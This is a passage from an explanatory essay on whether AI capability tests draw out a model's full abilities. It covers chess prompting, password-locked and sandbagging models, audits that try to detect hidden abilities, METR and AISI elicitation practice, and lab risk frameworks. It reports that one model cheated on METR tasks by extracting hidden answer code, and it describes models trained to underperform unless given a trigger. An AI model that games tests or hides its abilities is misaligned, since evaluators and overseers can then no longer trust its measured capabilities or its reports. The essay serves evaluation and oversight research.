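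That limit on effort doesn't show that prompt wording matters as much in other fields as it does in chess. But hidden abilities could also be harder to find in fields without a standard format. Chess testers had an obvious format to try, and Chapman points out that for less familiar tasks nobody may know the best way to present the information.

Another objection is that an ability may not matter if ordinary users can't reach it. Someone choosing a chess tutor on the ChatGPT website needs to know the quality of play on that website. A test in the chat window is a good way to measure this, but a poor result shows only that the product plays badly, not that the model cannot play.

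But a prompt that is hard to discover can be easy to copy. Within hours of Slatton's second post, other people were beating Stockfish with similar prompts. When an ability is dangerous, the most skilled users matter more than the average user. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore treats malicious users as varying in prompting skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford.

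Enthusiasts also claimed too much from a handful of games, and the games people post online are a selected sample. If a model that can't play chess well had a 1% chance of producing an impressive game, and 100 people each tried once, the chance that at least one of them would get an impressive game is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Acher's hundreds of games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ruled out luck as the explanation for its good play. But a good game can show that a model is able to play without showing how strong it is or how it chooses its moves.

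### Hiding an ability on purpose

When a model fails naturally, testers don't know how much ability the model has, so they can't tell how well their methods for drawing it out work. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. They fine-tuned models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password and compared the result with the model's score with it.

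In the coding test, the locked model had seven billion parameters, and without the password it imitated a model with one billion. The other main tasks were mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

In tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one category of problems usually unlocked the others too, even when each category had its own password.

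Poor demonstrations were less useful, even in large numbers. Locked models trained on demonstrations from the weaker model Llama 7B did better than Llama, but often far worse than they did with the password. This is a problem for tests of abilities that no available expert or model can demonstrate well. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and think their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

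They also tried reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This recovered most of the performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, but only if the model's first attempts were good enough. In mathematics, the model was imitating a very weak model, so it rarely found a correct solution and received few rewards.

These results support the suggestion that Chapman's fine-tuning would have worked better with correct moves than with the model's own best answers. But gpt-3.5-turbo already made many legal moves that it could have learned from, so a lack of good attempts may not have been the problem.

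A password is a much simpler switch than anything likely to hide an ability naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models specifically to do the tasks well, which may have made the hidden skill easier to bring out. Fine-tuning might also hide abilities only superficially, so they trained very small models with the password lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models still worked, but it took two to four times as much data.

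Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers could recognize sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. The researchers, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two without training the models. It classified one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

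Recovering the hidden abilities was much easier than identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while prompting was unreliable and demonstrations of other tasks didn't work. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. That helps a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, but it means a jump after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own.

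*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a lock that hides a model's ability unless the prompt contains a password. The lock is designed to be harder to break because the model's internal representations also change when the password is missing. The researchers needed an example of better behaviour that didn't depend on the password, so they supplied the beginning of the model's answer. This partly recovered the hidden ability without training. GPT-4o's chess improved in a similar way when its answer began with the game record.

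### Have the testers tried hard enough?

Testers can't try every prompt, but they can check whether their methods would have found an ability if the model had it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model whose approximate score is known, and suggests also testing a password-locked model. This gives a rough estimate of how often a model that has the ability fails the test, which was the most important number in the Bayesian example.

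METR's guidelines also sort failures by how easy they are likely to be to fix. A "spurious" failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and goes away with a bug fix, a small amount of training or a better program around the model. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. A third category covers trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble in another. Under the guidelines, testers should repair spurious failures or count those attempts as successes. They should try to fix real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave uncorrected any that remain in the final test.

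This partly answers Acher's question about whether to assess GPT or a corrected GPT. An unfinished promotion such as `gxh8=` looks spurious, so a tester could add the missing queen. Moving a pinned piece looks like a real failure and should count against the model. Playing badly in a chat format is harder to classify, because it looks like a simple formatting problem but Chapman's fine-tuning didn't remove it. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

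At the end of a test, METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better. Slatton could honestly have made the first declaration on 6 September 2023. The advice that led to his later success came from another user, which supports METR's further suggestion that a second team try to beat the result.

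Testers can also check whether the score is still rising when they stop. If it is, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. In its cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks it could handle from about 40 minutes of a person's work to about four hours. AISI now tests models at several budgets so that it can tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or too small a budget.

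A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit on a model's ability than failure in a chat window is, but the format may be what limits the score, as it may have been for GPT-5.5 on chessbenchllm.

### What testers and developers do now

METR's recent reports show how much work it takes to support a claim about a model's limits. In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then looked for ways in which this could be a serious underestimate:

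- It tried OpenAI's own program for running the model on coding tasks, which gave worse results than METR's.
- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- It removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance, without independently verifying it. Outsiders testing GPT-4's chess in 2023 had no such help, and a hint about PGN records could have saved them a lot of time.

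More effort does not always produce a clear answer. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and based its conclusions partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Acher faced a much milder version of this problem when deciding how to count illegal outputs.

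METR now also asks for evidence that no test of a finished model can provide. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's own AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI development.

AISI's protocol describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

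By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all planning to use fine-tuning in their tests of dangerous abilities, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, that it is investing in better elicitation techniques for several areas of concern. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. In its preview report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

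OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies similar caution to a new model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests showed large improvements in Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Under this standard, a company can't clear a model just because it failed a test that a capable model would often fail too.
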